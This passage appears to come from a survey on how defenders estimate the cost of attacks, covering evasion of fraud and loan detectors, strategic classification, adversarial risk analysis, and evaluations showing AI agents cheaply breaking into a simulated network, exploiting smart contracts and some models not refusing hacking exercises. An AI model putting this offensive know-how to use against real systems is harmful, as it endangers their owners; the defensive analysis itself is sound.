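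Because c̄ is never too high, the training covers every attack that the assumed attacker could afford, along with some impossible ones. The bank would have a guarantee if a solver proved that the finished model labeled all of these correctly, but training alone doesn't provide one. Twenty small steps may not reach the worst alteration, and the trained model may still mislabel some altered records. Kireev and colleagues then tested the models with greedy search, which can also miss attacks, so their results are good evidence about the attacks it tried but don't prove that every attack below the budget fails.

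The training method works only on models whose output changes smoothly with the input, so the defended models were all versions of TabNet, a neural network for tables. Greedy search got nearly every card-fraud test example past an undefended TabNet, for an average profit of about $125. The attack success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, a simple linear model. But logistic regression was only 62% accurate, so a bank using it would make more mistakes on ordinary payments.

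### What did the defenses achieve?

Kireev and colleagues compare each defended model with an undefended model and with one that ignores every field the attacker can change. The defended model is worth using only if it is harder to evade than the first and more accurate than the second.

| Data | Accuracy with no defense | Accuracy without the changeable fields | Accuracy of random guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
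|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% | 1% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% | 27% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 69% |

A defender needs no search to prove that the model that ignores the changeable fields is robust, but that model can still miss fraud that nobody has disguised. On the Twitter data, its results were so close to the undefended model's that the researchers didn't test any other defense there.

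When the defender trained a model for attackers with an assumed fixed budget, real attackers with fixed budgets had substantial success only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. The model did badly when the guess was far too low, such as when it was trained for a budget of 10 and faced attackers with 1,000. Those figures fit the home-loan experiments, where an applicant with $10 can buy a SIM card or make a few trivial changes. With $1,000, the same applicant can put a car in their name or buy a fake diploma, and training has barely prepared the model for either. On the card data, an attacker with $1,000 has no more options than one with $20.30.

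Training a model against attackers with fixed budgets did little to stop profit-seeking attackers on the loan data, and at one setting, a budget of $4,000, it raised their profit. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between fixed-budget and profit-seeking attackers. The size of the budgets probably matters too. An applicant who wants a $500,000 loan and at least $10,000 in profit will spend up to $490,000, but the largest fixed budget listed for training on the loan data was $10,000. On the card data, where this training helped, the strictest version assumed a budget of $30, which is enough to pay for every possible change.

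Profit-seeking attackers made less profit against models trained to resist them than against equally accurate models trained to resist attackers with fixed budgets. Neither training method was consistently better against attackers with fixed budgets. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training against profit-seekers when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

The most impressive result on the loans depends on an unsafe assumption. A model trained for a margin of $1 million cut the attackers' success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. But a lender who uses this margin assumes that nobody will commit fraud for less than $1 million in profit. Loans of up to $1 million get a budget of zero, so the model trains on them as if nobody would alter them. The smallest margin listed for training on the loans was $300,000. These experiments therefore don't show how accurate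 the model would be if it had to resist applicants who would commit fraud for any profit.

In some of the card-fraud tests, the thief could increase the gain by raising the payment, at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. Raising a payment from $200 to $300 left the thief's profit the same, so a profit-seeking thief could try to fool the detector this way for free. The models hadn't been trained against this change. Some models trained for large margins, and so against fewer attacks, were more robust than those trained for small margins. A bank can include such changes in an exact search by adding the payment amount to the graph and counting lost gain as a cost and added gain as a saving.

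### When more caution gives less robustness

Chen and colleagues changed how cutoffs are chosen in decision trees. For each possible cutoff, their method finds the training examples that an attacker could push across it, and puts each one on whichever side makes the cutoff perform worse. It then picks the cutoff that performs best with the examples placed this way.

In an example with six records, one cutoff separates the two classes perfectly, but an attacker can push two records across it, leaving four of the six correct. A different cutoff gets one record wrong, but no record is close enough to cross it, so it gets five of the six right with or without an attack. The method picks the second cutoff, giving up some accuracy without an attack for a better result under attack.

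The researchers used the method to train 19 detectors of spam links on Twitter, with different assumptions about how far attackers could change each feature. They then used an exact solver to find the cheapest evasions. The table shows the results for ordinary training and for one group of five detectors. The first column gives the assumed limit on the easiest changes, as a percentage of a feature's largest value. The limits on harder changes rise in proportion.

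| Assumed limit on the easiest changes | Accuracy | Harmless links wrongly flagged | Average cost of the cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| 8% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| 12% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| 20% | 96.96% | 4.10% | 0.064 |
| 28% | 94.38% | 4.25% | 0.043 |
| 32% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

The model with the 12% limit raised the average cost of evasion from 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6. It would also flag about 409 of every 10,000 harmless links, compared with 89 under ordinary training. The 8% model seems to offer a better trade-off, since it raised the cost by a factor of 9.9 with half as many false alarms.

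Beyond 12%, the detector became easier to evade as the assumed attacker got stronger, and at 28% and 32% it was also less accurate. This is consistent with the proof that preparing for too strong an attacker is safe, because training against an attacker doesn't ensure that the model withstands it. The detector probably got worse because an attacker with very wide limits can push many records across almost any cutoff, which leaves the training little basis for choosing a good one. But in another group of four detectors, wider limits made evasion harder, at least up to a point.

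The 10.6-fold increase is exact for the costs that Chen and colleagues assumed, because the solver finds the true minimum for each link. Those costs are relative weights, so the table can't show how many dollars a spammer would need. An average can also hide links that cost very little to disguise. This measure also gives the hardest changes an infinite cost, which is unsafe if some spammer can make them. When every change had a finite cost, the best detector trained for that measure still achieved a tenfold increase, from 0.009 to 0.090.

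Chen and colleagues also compared their cost-based detectors with three that an earlier method had trained against a uniform distance. At similar accuracy, the cost-based detectors worked better. One was 97.8% accurate, wrongly flagged 2.65% of harmless links and had an average evasion cost of 0.104. The most accurate distance-based detector was 96.6% accurate, wrongly flagged 5.49% of harmless links and had an average evasion cost of 0.080. The strictest distance-based detector had an evasion cost of 0.156, higher than any of the 19 cost-based detectors on the same measure, but it was only 91.9% accurate and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless links, which would make it hard to use.

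### Recent work still measures distance

The experiments above that measure the cost of evasion in dollars date from 2018 and 2022. Newer work on tabular models has mostly gone back to measuring an attacker's changes by distance, or has tried to improve on distance, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did in 2025. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, also from 2025, trains a model against small changes measured by L∞ distance.

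*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests large models that can handle many different tables. It uses two existing attacks, partly because they come with ready-made datasets and rules about which records are realistic. This makes results easier to compare, but the rules don't distinguish realistic records that are cheap for an attacker to produce from those that are expensive.

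Exact methods also still have trouble with large models. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares an approximate counting method with exact counting. The approximation's error was usually negligible, but it could be measured only where the exact count finished in time. A nearly correct count can be enough to compare two models, but it can't rule out that an attack exists below the bound.

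A proof that a model withstands every small change to its inputs can leave out cheap attacks that make larger changes. Gerlach and colleagues checked card-fraud models against changes of up to about 0.00015 in any field. These changes cut the accuracy of an ordinary random forest from 77% to 10%, while a forest trained with a robust method called Groot stayed at 76%. But the researchers turned categories into numbers on a line, so switching from one device type to another moves that field thousands of times further than the limit allows. The proof for the Groot forest therefore doesn't cover a thief who spends ten cents on changing the device.

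## When is a range or a probability distribution better than a single lower bound?

A low estimate of the cost of changing one's data can do harm when honest people also make changes to get accepted. A loan applicant may tidy up their finances before applying, and a student may hire a tutor before an entrance exam, whereas someone buying groceries doesn't switch phones to get past a fraud detector. A lender who underestimates the cost of such changes will set a high bar to keep out unqualified applicants, and qualified applicants won't be able to reach it either.

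Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose score reaches a minimum. Unqualified applicants start at 600 and qualified ones at 640. A loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, so they will raise their score to the minimum if doing so costs less than $1,000. Raising the score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

| True cost of one point | Most points an applicant will buy | Bars that sort everyone correctly |
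|---|---|---|
| $10 | Just under 100 | 700 to just under 740 |
| $20 | Just under 50 | 650 to just under 690 |

If the lender assumes $10 and sets the bar at 720, but a point costs $20, it rejects everyone. If it assumes $20 and sets the bar at 670, but a point costs $10, it accepts everyone. When 30% of applicants are qualified, the low estimate misjudges 30% of applicants and the high estimate misjudges 70%. When 80% are qualified, the low estimate is worse because it rejects all the qualified applicants.

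### How bad can a small error be?

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that any error in the cost estimate can ruin accuracy in the worst case. They study linear classifiers and use a matrix to describe how much it costs to move in each direction. Their Theorem 3.1 takes any two cost functions c₁ and c₂ with different matrices, and any number p from 0 to ½. There is then a population for which:

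1. Under each cost function, some classifier makes no errors after people have responded to it.
2. Any classifier that makes no errors under c₁ has an error rate of p under c₂, and any classifier that makes no errors under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − p under c₁.

(The published theorem ends with "under c₂", which would contradict itself. The proof shows that it should be c₁.)

The lender's problem is a simple case of the theorem, with c₁ at $10 a point, c₂ at $20 and p = 0.3. The error matters here because applicants can move 50 points further at $10 than at $20, and the two groups start only 40 points apart. If qualified applicants started at 680, any bar from 700 to just under 730 would work at both costs. The theorem lets the population depend on the two costs, so the groups can always be placed close enough together for the error to matter. This rules out a guarantee that holds for every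 population, but in many populations a small error would not matter.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyze a more natural population, with two equally common groups whose features follow bell curves. Let m be the distance from each group's average to the midpoint between them, σ the spread within each group, and d the error in the estimate of how far people can move. Their result implies that

accuracy = ½ [Φ((m − d)/σ) + Φ((m + d)/σ)]

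where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If m is 2σ, accuracy is 97.7% with no error. It falls to 92.0% when d is σ, 75.0% when d is 2σ and 51.1% when d is 4σ. Changing the sign of d makes no difference, so in this population a low estimate does exactly as much harm as an equally large error in the other direction.

Errors in estimating the price of a change matter most when the change is cheap. At $1 a point, $1,000 buys 1,000 points, and at $2 it buys 500. At $50 a point, the same one-dollar error changes the number only from 20 to about 19.6.

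This is consistent with the proof that low estimates are safe against attackers. With the bar at 720, no unqualified applicant gets a loan at either price. The only mistakes are rejections of qualified applicants, and the proof doesn't guarantee that honest people can meet the lender's requirements.

### Planning for a set of costs

Instead of relying on one estimate, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld choose the classifier with the best worst case over a set C of plausible costs:

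minimize over classifiers the maximum over c in C of the error under c

If the lender knows that a point costs between $10 and $16, a bar of 700 sorts everyone correctly. An unqualified applicant needs 100 points, which cost at least $1,000, and a qualified one needs 60, which cost at most $960. The lender has used a lower bound on the cost to unqualified applicants and an upper bound on the cost to qualified ones.

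If the range extends to $20, no bar prevents errors at every price. With 30% of applicants qualified, a bar of 700 keeps the error rate at or below 30%. With 80% qualified, the lender does better with a bar of 680, which accepts the unqualified 20% if points are cheap and makes no errors if they cost $20. A lender who plans for the whole range may therefore set a lower bar than one who plans only for the lowest price.

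Even when data have many features, a cost function affects a linear classifier only through how far it lets people move their total score, so it is practical to search the set for the worst cost. The software finds that cost, adjusts the classifier to do better against it, and repeats. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the classifier's worst-case performance approaches the best possible, measured by a standard substitute for the error rate. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the part of the remaining gap that comes from stopping early. Their work is entirely theoretical, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the true cost lies outside the set. They conjecture that performance would then get worse gradually.

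A lender that can revise its model might learn from how people respond to it. Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, use data from earlier rounds to estimate which changes people can make. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld designed their method for decisions where even one bad round would be unacceptable.

The classifier can also change the costs. When US colleges made admission tests optional, demand for test preparation fell and applicants spent more on essay coaching and other activities. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) therefore let the set of plausible costs next year depend on the classifier a college uses this year. They tested the idea on simulated applicants with realistic test scores and numbers of activities.

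| Errors per 100 applicants | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that anticipates its effect on costs | 26.8 | 7.4 |
| Classifier that ignores it | 25.9 | 23.7 |

The first classifier gave up a little accuracy in the first year for a large improvement in the second. But the experiment drew the second year's costs from the set the method assumed, so it doesn't show what happens when that set is wrong. Alhanouti and colleagues also overestimate how far applicants can move, to make the problem easier to solve. As a result, the method is less likely to admit unqualified applicants but more likely to reject qualified ones. They consider this reasonable where admitting an unqualified person is worse than rejecting a qualified one, but the same assumption led to the rejection of the lender's qualified applicants.

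### Simulating the attacker's decision

A probability distribution is more useful than a range when a defender has to decide how much to spend, because it also shows how likely each possible cost is. Suppose a thief needs a new card to get a $15 payment through, and the bank thinks the card is equally likely to cost anything from $1 to $21. There is a 70% chance that the card costs less than $15 and the fraud is profitable, so the bank expects to lose $10.50. A $5 check that stops the fraud is worth buying. If the card were equally likely to cost anything from $11 to $31, the chance would be 20% and the expected loss $3, so the check would cost more than it saved. If the bank knew only that the card costs at least $1, it couldn't rule the attack out, but it also couldn't calculate the expected loss.

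The 70% can mean two things. If prices vary between thieves, about 700 out of 1,000 thieves in this position will attack. If all thieves face one market price that the bank doesn't know, either all 1,000 will attack or none will. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a small bank might not survive an attack by all 1,000.

Adversarial risk analysis extends this calculation to the attacker's whole decision. The defender assigns a probability distribution to everything it doesn't know about the attacker, including costs, gains, beliefs and attitude to risk.

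1. Pick one possible defense.
2. Draw an attacker at random from the distributions.
3. Work out what that attacker would do on seeing the defense.
4. Repeat many times, and use the share of runs that end in each attack as its probability.
5. Do the same for every defense, and choose the one with the best average result for the defender.

Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, apply the method to a Spanish document-management firm with 60 people and 90 computers. A competitor might flood the firm's website with traffic to knock it offline and take its customers. The competitor can make up to 30 attempts, each costing €792 for a day's use of hijacked computers. A successful attempt takes the site down for about four hours on average, and each hour costs the firm roughly €7,800 to €12,500 in business, all of which goes to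 the competitor. (The printed formula omits the conversion from market share to euros.) Experts put the chance of getting caught at about 0.2% per attempt and the average loss if caught at €2.43 million.

The firm can buy protection that absorbs a certain amount of traffic, measured in gigabits per second (Gbps). The researchers simulated 1,000 competitors for each level of protection.

| Protection | Cost | Runs in which the competitor attacks | Number of attempts |
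|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | All | 18–30 |
| 2 Gbps | €2,400 | All | 18–30 |
| 5 Gbps | €3,600 | All | 12–30 |
| 10 Gbps | €4,800 | All | 1–30 |
| 1,000 Gbps | €12,000 | None | 0 |

The best combination was the €12,000 protection with a firewall, a fire-detection system and comprehensive insurance.

At most levels of protection, the distributions made no difference to whether the competitor attacked. Without protection, an average attempt brings in about €40,600, far more than the €792 it costs plus an expected penalty of about €4,900. With 1,000 Gbps of protection, attacks that average 5 Gbps have practically no chance of succeeding.

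The result for 10 Gbps is more fragile. By the firm's own figures, only about 3% of attempts would get through, so the competitor would gain about €1,200 per attempt on average before costs and penalties, and lose about €4,500 after them. A competitor who didn't care about risk would not attack, and the firm could save €7,200 by choosing the cheaper protection. The simulated competitor attacks anyway, probably in part because Rios Insua and colleagues assume that it strongly enjoys risk, which makes the rare, huge penalty matter less. Random variation in the simulation may explain the rest. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that many inputs are matters of judgment and that the top options score almost the same. They recommend checking whether small changes to the inputs alter the answer, but don't report such a check.

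*Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* (Rajala, 2026), a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, applies the method to two more organizations. The first is a water utility that faces bursts of traffic like those in the Spanish case. The model covers the number and size of the bursts, the hours of downtime, the fine if the attacker gets caught, and the utility's insurance.

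The second is a nursing home facing an attacker who demands a ransom. The home can require a second proof of identity at login, install software that detects intruders, and keep backups that nobody can alter. The attacker chooses the ransom after estimating how much the home would pay, and doesn't know for certain whether the home has insurance. The model keeps the attacker's beliefs separate from the home's because the attacker's decision depends on what the attacker believes. For example, the attacker might expect the backups to fail even though the home is confident they will work.

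Rajala's thesis rejects a defense only if an alternative is at least as good on both protection and price and better on one of them. Keeping all the remaining defenses, instead of only the one with the best average result, lets the organization choose how much to spend. Rajala reports that choosing the inputs and running the calculations were both considerable challenges, but that building the model was useful in itself because it clarified what each side knows.

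Ordinary game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and the defender can update them as evidence comes in. But the defender can be confident in beliefs that are wrong, and running more simulations won't correct a distribution based on them.

### Ranges without probabilities

A defender who can't justify any probabilities can still compare defenses over a range. In a security game, the defender commits to a defense, and the attacker sees it before choosing a target. When payoffs are intervals, the defender knows only a lower and an upper limit for what each outcome is worth. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) cites earlier work on such intervals and on minimizing regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best choice in hindsight.

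Suppose a bank is considering two new fraud checks, one full and one partial. If stolen cards are cheap, thieves will attack unless the full check is in place. If cards are expensive, thieves won't attack whether or not the bank adds a check.

| Bank's choice | Total loss if cards are cheap | Total loss if cards are expensive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new check | $100,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
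| Light check | $75,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Full check | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

A bank that wants the smallest worst-case loss chooses the full check, as does a bank that relies on a lower bound for the price of cards. A bank that wants the smallest worst-case regret chooses the light check, because it is never more than $25,000 worse than the best option. A bank that minimizes its average loss needs the probability that cards are cheap. It should do nothing if that probability is below 50%, buy the light check if it is between 50% and 90%, and buy the full check if it is above 90%.

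When an attack has several uncertain steps, the defender also has to decide whether all the estimates could be badly wrong at once. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) gives each estimate its own interval and adds up the possible errors along the attacker's route on a logarithmic scale. If the true value at each of four steps could be double the estimate, the attacker's return for the whole route could be 16 times the estimate. The paper suggests that a rounder set of possible errors, which excludes extreme errors at all steps at once, would be less conservative. With an ellipsoid of matching width, the factor falls from 16 to 4. But if one person made all four estimates from the same reports, the errors could easily coincide, and 16 would be the safer figure.

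### Plotting results against the attacker's strength

A defender can also avoid choosing a single attacker budget by plotting the share of attacks that succeed at a range of budgets. Researchers call this plot a security evaluation curve. For the card-fraud detector, the curve might show 5% of frauds getting through at a budget of $1, still 5% at $15, and 60% at $21, which is enough to pay for every change.

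Halving every price has the same effect as doubling the budget, so the curve also shows what happens if all the prices are wrong by the same factor. If a bank's price estimates could be twice the true prices, it should read the curve at twice the budget it expects. This doesn't work if only one price is wrong, since that can change which attacks are cheapest. The curves of two detectors can also cross, and then the better choice depends on how strong the attackers are.

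Attackers can differ in how well they choose targets instead of in how much money they have. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) compares defenses against attackers who range from careless to almost perfectly rational. One defense is designed for an attacker who always makes the best choice, and the other for one who often makes mistakes. On a network with 16 nodes, the second defense did slightly better at all four levels of rationality tested, with an average score of −77.25 against −77.44 for the first. In 25 variations of another game, its advantage ranged from 46% to 175%. Planning for the most rational attacker was therefore not the most cautious choice in these tests. One reason is that such a plan can leave several targets equally attractive, and the defender may then predict wrongly which one the attacker will pick.

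### When attack costs set the size of the range

Each of these methods leaves open how wide the range should be. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive the width from the attacker's costs. They model an attack as a change in the probabilities of a defender's losses, from a distribution P to a worse one, Q. The more Q differs from P, the more the attacker has to pay. An attacker chooses Q to maximize

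λ E_Q[X] − D(Q‖P)/δ

Here X is the loss, E_Q[X] is its average under Q, and λ is how much the attacker values causing harm. D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much Q differs from P, and δ is larger for attackers who can change the probabilities more cheaply. The attacker's best choice of Q multiplies the probability of each loss x by a factor proportional to e^(λδx). The product λδ therefore determines how far the defender should expect the probabilities to move. If there are several possible attackers, the defender uses the largest λδ.

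Suppose a firm normally has a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If x is measured in millions of dollars, an attacker with λδ = 1 raises that chance to 2.7%, one with λδ = 3 to 17%, and one with λδ = 5 to 60%.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the firm's risk by

log(E_P[e^(λδX)]) / (λδ)

which is about $181,000 for the last attacker. The firm shouldn't treat this as a forecast. With a 60% chance of losing $1 million, it can expect to lose about $600,000. The formula gives a lower figure because it subtracts what the attacker spends, and that money doesn't compensate the firm.

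The measured risk can also become infinite. In one version of the model, losses arrive at random and the chance of a larger loss falls exponentially with its size. If the firm expects one loss, averaging $1 million, the measured risk is $2 million at λδ = 0.5, $10 million at 0.9 and infinite at 1. When λδ is close to 1, a small error in the attacker's cost greatly changes the measured risk. The firm can keep the measured risk finite by making the largest losses impossible, for example by capping transfers. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative, and nobody has measured λδ for a real attacker.

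*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to control systems. In its model, the attacker sees the design and then chooses, within a budget, which set of attacks will be possible.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the defender must supply | What it guarantees if the inputs are right | What goes wrong if they are guesses |
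|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | A figure that the true cost can't fall below | No attacker within the assumed limits gets through | Too high a figure gives false assurance, and too low a figure can shut out honest people |
| Best worst case over a set | Lower and upper limits on cost | The smallest worst-case error | There is no guarantee outside the set, and a very wide set can make the classifier useless |
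| Smallest regret | Limits on cost, and the loss from each option | The smallest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight | Wrong limits or a missing option can change the choice |
| Adversarial risk analysis | A distribution for each unknown | The best average result | A confident mistake about one input can change the recommendation |
| Security evaluation curve | Prices, and a range of budgets | The result at each budget, if the tests find the best attacks | Wrong relative prices change the shape of the curve |
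| Nagaraj and Lee's model | The cost of changing the probabilities, and the attacker's desire to cause harm | The attacker's best response | A small error can make the estimated risk infinite |

A lower bound is usually enough when the defender only needs to rule out attacks and honest people don't have to change their data. A lender or college also needs an upper bound, because some of its qualified applicants have to change their data too. Probabilities are most useful for deciding whether a defense is worth its price.

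The defender may not need a full distribution even then. If the Spanish firm's competitor made 30 attempts against the 10 Gbps protection, the firm would lose about €36,000 on average. The stronger protection costs €7,200 more, so on average it pays for itself if there is more than about a 20% chance of such a campaign. The firm can discuss that one probability with its experts without first agreeing on how much its competitor enjoys risk.

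## What can make a lower bound on cost false?

The bank's lower bound of $1 per payment depends on two claims: every card costs the thief at least $3, and no card is used for more than three payments. Either claim could be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The bank may not notice for weeks, because a fraud that gets past the detector looks like an honest payment until the cardholder complains.

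### An attack that nobody listed

Suppose the bank proves that its detector flags every version of a payment that a thief can produce for less than $20. A thief then phones the bank, pretends to be the customer and persuades an employee to release the payment, which costs the thief almost nothing. The proof is still correct, but it covers only changes to the payment.

Encryption can fail in a similar way. Cryptographers usually can't prove that a method is hard to break, so they judge its strength by the best attack anyone knows. If that attack needs 2⁸⁰ calculations, at the $4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ that Singh and colleagues charged for a hash, it costs about $57 trillion. Like the cost of any known attack, this is only an upper bound on the cheapest one. People treat it as a lower bound because many experts have looked for something better and failed. If someone then finds a method that needs 2⁵⁰ calculations,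 the cost drops to about $53,000. (Both numbers of calculations are invented.)

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't calculate how far off the old estimates were.

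The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so an estimate that ignored them may have been too high from the start. Until now, though, an attacker also had to discover them, which may have been very expensive. Anyone who gets a copy of the method avoids that fixed cost. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, but they also point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research.

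Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is much like Schechter's argument from an unclaimed reward, and it has the same limit. Years of failed attempts are good evidence that a system can resist the people and tools behind those attempts, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a more capable model.

Switching to different mathematics avoids the known weaknesses but doesn't rule out new ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

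Estimates can also miss routes into ordinary computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. An estimate that counted only planted routes would have put the cost of breaking in at infinity, because there were none. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of model use. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no defenders were watching the network, so a real attack might cost more.

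A defender can't estimate the cost of an attack nobody has thought of, but can design the system so that one such attack isn't enough to break it. For example, a company can encrypt its data with two methods based on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. The attack then costs at least as much as breaking the stronger method, and the bound holds if either estimate is right. If each method had an independent 10% chance of a hidden weakness, there would be a 1% chance that both did. The true chance could be higher, because a model that finds one weakness may be good at finding the other.

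Being able to replace a broken part quickly also helps. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to switch their systems to post-quantum methods. They now plan to finish by the middle of 2027, starting with the most critical systems.

### When software replaces skilled labor

An attack that takes 40 hours of skilled work and brings in $1,000 is worthwhile only for someone who values an hour at less than $25. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the average salary of a US penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission, as $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. A defender might therefore conclude that the attack can't be profitable.

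Lin and colleagues compared ten such professionals with AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on a university network of about 8,000 computers. Two versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18.21 and $59 an hour to run. The table shows what the 40-hour attack would cost at these rates if an agent needed as many hours as a person.

| Who does the work | Cost of the attack | Profit on a $1,000 prize |
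|---|---|---|
| Human at $60 an hour | $2,400 | −$1,400 |
| Agent at $59 an hour | $2,360 | −$1,360 |
| Agent at $18.21 an hour | $728 | $272 |
| The same agent, plus two hours of human help | $848 | $152 |

The bound fails because the attacker no longer has to pay human wages, even though the defender's figure for those wages was right. A bound that priced labor at zero, as the bank's does, would still hold.

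The $59 version of the agent came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, while the $18.21 version came seventh, ahead of five. But an attacker needs only enough skill for the job. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the university's staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured what automated attacks could earn by testing agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. They ran every attack in simulation. GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 each, and found two it could exploit.

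| | Total | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

If a person paid $60 an hour had spent an hour on each contract, the search would have cost about $171,000, or $85,000 per flaw. A lower bound based on that wage would have been about 49 times too high.

The $109 average profit comes from only two flaws, so it could easily have been a loss. But costs are likely to fall. Xiao and colleagues call their cost figure a rough upper bound, because an attacker could skip unpromising contracts. Over four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median number of tokens (the small pieces of text that providers charge for) needed for a successful attack fell by 70.2%, although a chart caption in the same article gives 65.8%. If GPT-5's costs fell by 70.2%, the average profit per flaw would rise from $109 to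 about $1,330.

The attacker's gain can also change quickly. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the researchers tested it in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak in June. A safe upper bound on the gain has to be at least as high as that peak.

Cheaper labor also makes small targets worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, calculate the value of an attack as

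value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and developing the attack

In a hypothetical case where each victim is worth $1, a program with 10,000 users can bring in $10,000. An attacker who has to pay a specialist $50,000 to find a flaw won't attack it, but one who can find the flaw for $2,000 will make $8,000. Carlini and colleagues add that language models could raise the profit per victim, for instance by tailoring each ransom demand to what is on the victim's device.

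### Which model sets the price?

A lower bound should use the cheapest model that can carry out the attack, which may not be the best-known one. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of agents on smart contracts, DeepSeek V4 cost $0.37 per case and scored 36.6% at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45 per case, about twelve times the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 and scored 20.2%.

Training a model to refuse to help with attacks raises the attacker's costs only if every other capable model refuses too. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 39 hacking exercises, three times each. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. With a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt, it solved 86.4%, at $1.45 per solved exercise. With a limit of $0.80, it solved 76.1%, at $1.03 per solved exercise. These figures cover only the cost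 of using the model, and exercises with a known answer are easier to price than real targets.

Even a provider's list price can be too high for a lower bound. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. It found the attacks faster and more persistent but saw no new kinds of weakness. The attacks are easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. A defender who lowers the estimated cost of labor should therefore not assume that today's risk of detection will make up the difference.

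A cheap model run is not always a cheap attack, however. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the price of a working, reliable attack won't simply fall to the cost of running a model, because somebody has to check which of the reported flaws are real. In their formula, the cost of each confirmed flaw is

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) / (number of reports × share that are real)

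Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $1 each, a person at $60 an hour spends half an hour checking each one, and 5% describe real flaws. The cost is ($1,000 + $30,000)/50 = $620 per real flaw, of which the model accounts for only $20. But checking can also be automated. In the smart-contract tests, software checked whether the agent had ended up with more money. A defender should include the cost of human checking only if there is good reason to think a person has to do it.

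### Attackers who accept a loss

Some people attack for reasons other than money. Carlini and colleagues mention the Morris worm, an early attack on the internet that they attribute to curiosity, and the hackers who changed the US Department of Justice's website in 1996 to read "Department of Injustice". Other attackers want to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or disable another country's infrastructure.

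If an attacker will accept a loss of up to L, the margin τ is −L, and the most that attacker will spend is

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) + L

Someone who would pay $1,000 to embarrass the bank will spend up to $1,200 to get a $200 payment through. The bank may be right that fraud on this payment loses money, but that is no reason to expect this attacker to stay away.

A cost-bounded claim is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the attacker's motives. If no attack that costs less than $20 works, neither a curious student nor a saboteur can get through with $15. The claim can't be used to predict whether someone with $25 will try.

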